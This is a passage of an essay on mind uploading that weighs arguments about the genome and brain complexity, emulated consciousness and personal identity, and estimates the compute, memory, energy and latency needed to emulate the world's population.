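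Those dates are as uncertain as other forecasts, and Kendziorra has an interest in the answer because he runs a company that preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them. Still, 40 percent is high for something that sounds like science fiction. The worm date is later than the brain emulation project's date for insects, even though insects have hundreds of times as many neurons, so emulation specialists seem more hopeful than their colleagues.

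To test directly whether a scan captures memories, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still responds as the animal learned to. If an emulated fly avoided a smell that only the original fly had learned to avoid, this would be strong evidence that the scan had captured that memory.

### The genome and the complexity of the brain

Kurzweil had argued from the size of the genome for ten years before he used the argument against Allen and Greaves. In 2001, he put the useful information in the human genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word takes up. He accepted that describing the brain's connections would take about a million times more data. In his account, the genome specifies a simple starting design, and the connections then organize themselves, partly at random and partly through experience.

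In 2010, press reports of a talk by Kurzweil turned this into a claim that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the design of the brain is not in the genome at all. Genes specify proteins, and a brain grows through interactions among cells. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB's function depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment because they could not work it out from the sequence.

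Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome. He had meant that the genome's size limits how much information a brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that every program it runs must be simple. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* found Myers too harsh but mostly agreed with him, because a brain never exists without an environment. The visual cortex, for example, organizes itself properly only if it receives signals from the eyes.

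The program that trains a language model can be quite short, yet the finished weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes, and nobody could work them out from the program without the training text. Kurzweil is therefore right that a small design can produce a very complicated system, which is encouraging for someone who wants to build a mind of some kind. But it is little help with uploading, which has to reproduce one particular brain after decades of experience. Even identical twins, who start with the same genome, have different memories. The roadmap's estimate of 8,000 terabytes for level 4 is about 300 million times Kurzweil's larger figure of 25 million bytes for the brain's share of the genome, and a scan would have to supply nearly all of that data.

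Myers made a similar point. He wrote that neurons of the same type differ from one another, so an array of identical modules could never emulate Kurzweil's own brain. But he went too far when he claimed that simulating a brain would require knowing exactly how RHEB and every other protein works. This amounts to denying scale separation. The fly model leaves out almost all proteins, yet it made correct predictions about feeding.

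### Whether an emulation would have experiences

In 1995, five years before his manifesto, Lanier argued that even if an emulation talked just as the original person did, this would not show that it experienced anything. The title of his article, "You Can't Argue with a Zombie", refers to the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences.

Lanier supposes, for the sake of argument, that engineers replace a person's neurons with chips, one at a time, and then replace all the chips with a program on a single computer. The program is a very long list of numbers that the computer treats as instructions. Recording the movements of an enormous meteor shower would produce another such list, and among all possible computers there must be one that would treat it as the same program. If the program on the first computer is conscious, Lanier argues,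 then the meteor shower should be conscious too. He concludes that nothing is a computer in itself, and that people make something a computer by using it as one. He put this more simply in his 2010 book, writing that bits mean nothing "without a cultured person to interpret them". A virtual bullet doesn't exist unless somebody recognises it, whereas a real bullet can kill someone who doesn't know what it is.

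In a 1996 paper, Chalmers answered a very similar argument about whether a rock runs every program. He argued that a physical system runs a program only if its parts affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. A pocket calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 if someone had pressed 2 + 4. Anyone could decide after the fact that a certain meteor stands for "5", but a different question would not have changed the meteor's path. The special computer could respond correctly to every new input only if the structure of the brain were built into it, and then the meteors would contribute nothing.

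This defeats the meteor shower argument, and I think it also weakens the more general claim about bits. The meaning of a number on a bank's computer does depend on people, but a pacemaker's program keeps a heart beating whether or not anybody understands it. An emulated brain would also differ from a virtual bullet, because if it has experiences, the emulated person is there to interpret its bits. Lanier can rule this out only by assuming that an emulation has no experiences, which is what he set out to show.

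In 2001 Kurzweil accused Lanier of simply assuming, as the philosopher John Searle had, that a computer cannot be conscious. Lanier had written of a "circle of empathy" around the beings whose experience we take seriously, and had said that he chose to leave computers outside it. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the closing part of his reply, Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. He said computers could already accurately emulate a neuron or even a large cluster of them, and asked at what point Lanier could stop widening the circle.

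Kurzweil exaggerated what computers could do, given that researchers still can't fully emulate a worm. His question can also be used to argue against him. People don't usually think that a single neuron is conscious, so a computer that copies one perfectly doesn't obviously belong inside the circle either. Kurzweil also wrote in the same reply that no device could detect subjective experience without philosophical assumptions built into it. If so, neither he nor Lanier can show whether an emulation is conscious.

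Chalmers argues more carefully from gradual replacement. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the finished chip brain has no experiences, the person's experiences must have disappeared along the way. They might have vanished all at once, but it would be very strange if replacing one neuron out of billions made all the difference. Or they might have faded. At some stage the person would then look at a bright red tomato and see only a dull pink, but say and believe that they were seeing bright red. They would be wrong about their own experience while thinking perfectly clearly. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the experiences would most likely remain.

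People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. Brain damage explains their mistake, however, whereas the person in Chalmers's example reasons as well as ever. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts its premise that chips could reproduce all the effects neurons have on one another. Experiments may eventually show whether they could.

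Pigliucci rejects the idea that copying a structure in software is enough for consciousness. In *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014), he compares consciousness to photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every chemical reaction in a leaf without producing sugar, and consciousness may likewise need particular materials. The comparison is a fair warning, but some simulated processes do produce real results. A simulated computer that adds two numbers gets the real answer. The dispute is therefore about whether consciousness is more like making sugar or adding numbers, and Pigliucci gives no independent way to find out. He could also accept Chalmers's conclusion about chips, which are physical parts in a physical brain, and still doubt that a program that only represents those parts would be conscious.

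### Whether the copy is the same person

A conscious emulation with all of someone's memories might still be somebody else. Moravec distinguished two views. On the first, a person is a body, so destroying the brain kills the person whatever happens to the scan. On the second, which he preferred, a person is a pattern and survives in anything that carries the pattern on. This pattern view is the second of the six beliefs Lanier lists.

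The best objection to the pattern view starts with a scan that leaves your brain intact. You walk out of the clinic, and an emulation with your memories wakes up in a computer. You and the emulation then have different experiences, and if somebody offers to kill you painlessly because a copy exists, you will probably refuse. If the scan had destroyed your brain instead, it is hard to see why that would make the copy you. A reader's comment under the Skepticblog post compares this to moving a file to another disk. The computer copies the file and then deletes the original, which becomes obvious when the original can't be deleted.

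Chalmers describes an argument that a person could survive uploading. Suppose doctors replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month. Dave surely survives the first month, and there is no later month in which he obviously dies, so he seems to survive all hundred. He should also survive if the operations are a day or a minute apart. As the gaps shrink, the process becomes hard to distinguish from destroying the brain and starting the copy at once. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is much safer, but he remains uncertain whether a person would survive sudden uploading.

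Both arguments are persuasive, but they support opposite conclusions. The philosopher Derek Parfit's view that identity is not what matters may resolve the conflict. If two future people both continue your memories and character, they can't both be identical to you, since they are not identical to each other, but you might care about each of them nearly as much as you now care about your own future. That may comfort some people, though it falls short of the immortality in the story Lanier retells.

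Lanier also argues, in his 2010 book, that the singularity, like the Rapture, could "never be verified by the living". In his account, people might die in the flesh and stay conscious inside a computer, or a new superconsciousness might annihilate them in an instant, and nobody left behind could tell which had happened.

Researchers could test several of the standards of success that Sandberg and Bostrom list, including whether an emulation behaves more like one particular individual than like any other. Their roadmap does not try to meet two other standards on their list, that the emulation has experiences like the original's and that it is a continuation of the same person. Lanier is right about these two. If an emulation said "It worked, I'm still here," that would prove little, because an emulation that behaved like the original would say so even if it had no experiences or was a different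 person. The upload might still have succeeded, but the family would have to decide without proof.

Even the test of behaviour has become harder to trust. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but when asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they can imitate behaviour without copying the structure that produced it. A grieving family could mistake such a model for a person. It would help to check facts that only the dead person and a friend knew, and to compare the model's activity with recordings of the original brain.

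### Room for everyone

In the story, the global brain is so large that it could easily hold everybody. This can be checked, at least roughly. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's AI chips at more than 15 million times the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the total has kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, it was near 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second by October. For eight billion people, the roadmap's estimates give:

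| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One emulation at normal speed | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Eight billion emulations | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| People the world's AI chips could run | 40,000 | 4 |
| How many times more computing everyone would need | 200,000 | 2 billion |

So all the AI chips in the world could simulate the brains of a small town's population if neurons are as simple as level 4 assumes, but only those of one family if level 5 is right.

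Memory may be the tighter limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing the 8,000 terabytes for one person at level 4 would take 100,000 of them, a hundred times as many as the calculations require. The estimate of 40,000 people then falls to about 400. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing speed, to limit simulations of mammal brains.

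Other estimates are lower. If the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron also hold for human ones, a simple emulation would need 3 to 40 times less processing than the roadmap's level 4. The world's chips would still be at least 5,000 times too slow to emulate everyone. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a claim that computers with about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second already exceed the basic functional capacity of a brain, which would make the chips only 200 times too slow. But this claim compares how well machines and brains do certain tasks, and a machine that does a person's work by a different method is not an upload of that person.

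If the world's processing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, there would be enough for level 4 in about 10 years and for level 5 in about 18. The electricity needed makes such growth very unlikely. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so one person at level 4 would need 700 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Eight billion people would need about 1,600 times as much electricity as the world now generates. At level 5 they would need over 300 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If chips became twice as efficient every two years, the whole population could run at level 4 in about 21 years, but this would use as much electricity as the world now generates for all purposes.

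Distance could also slow an emulation run on a network that spans the planet. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, even on a direct cable. A level 4 emulation needs 1,000 steps a second. If its neurons were spread around the world and every step had to wait for the most distant ones, it could run only ten steps a second, and one second of thought would take 100 seconds. At level 5, which needs 10,000 steps a second, one second of thought would take nearly 17 minutes.

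Some neurons would not have to wait like this, because signals inside a real brain also take time. If two regions exchange signals with a delay of 10 milliseconds, their simulations could be up to 2,000 kilometres apart. Simulations of neighbouring neurons, which respond to one another within about a millisecond, would have to be much closer together. In practice each mind would probably run inside a single data centre, and the network would connect separate minds much as telephones do now.

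A delay of a tenth of a second hardly disturbs a telephone call. But believers in the singularity usually expect uploaded minds to think much faster than we do, and signals between them still could not travel faster than light. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would wait at least 200 seconds of its own time for a reply from someone on the other side of the world. The faster such minds became, the more isolated they would be from one another, and the less the network would resemble a single brain.
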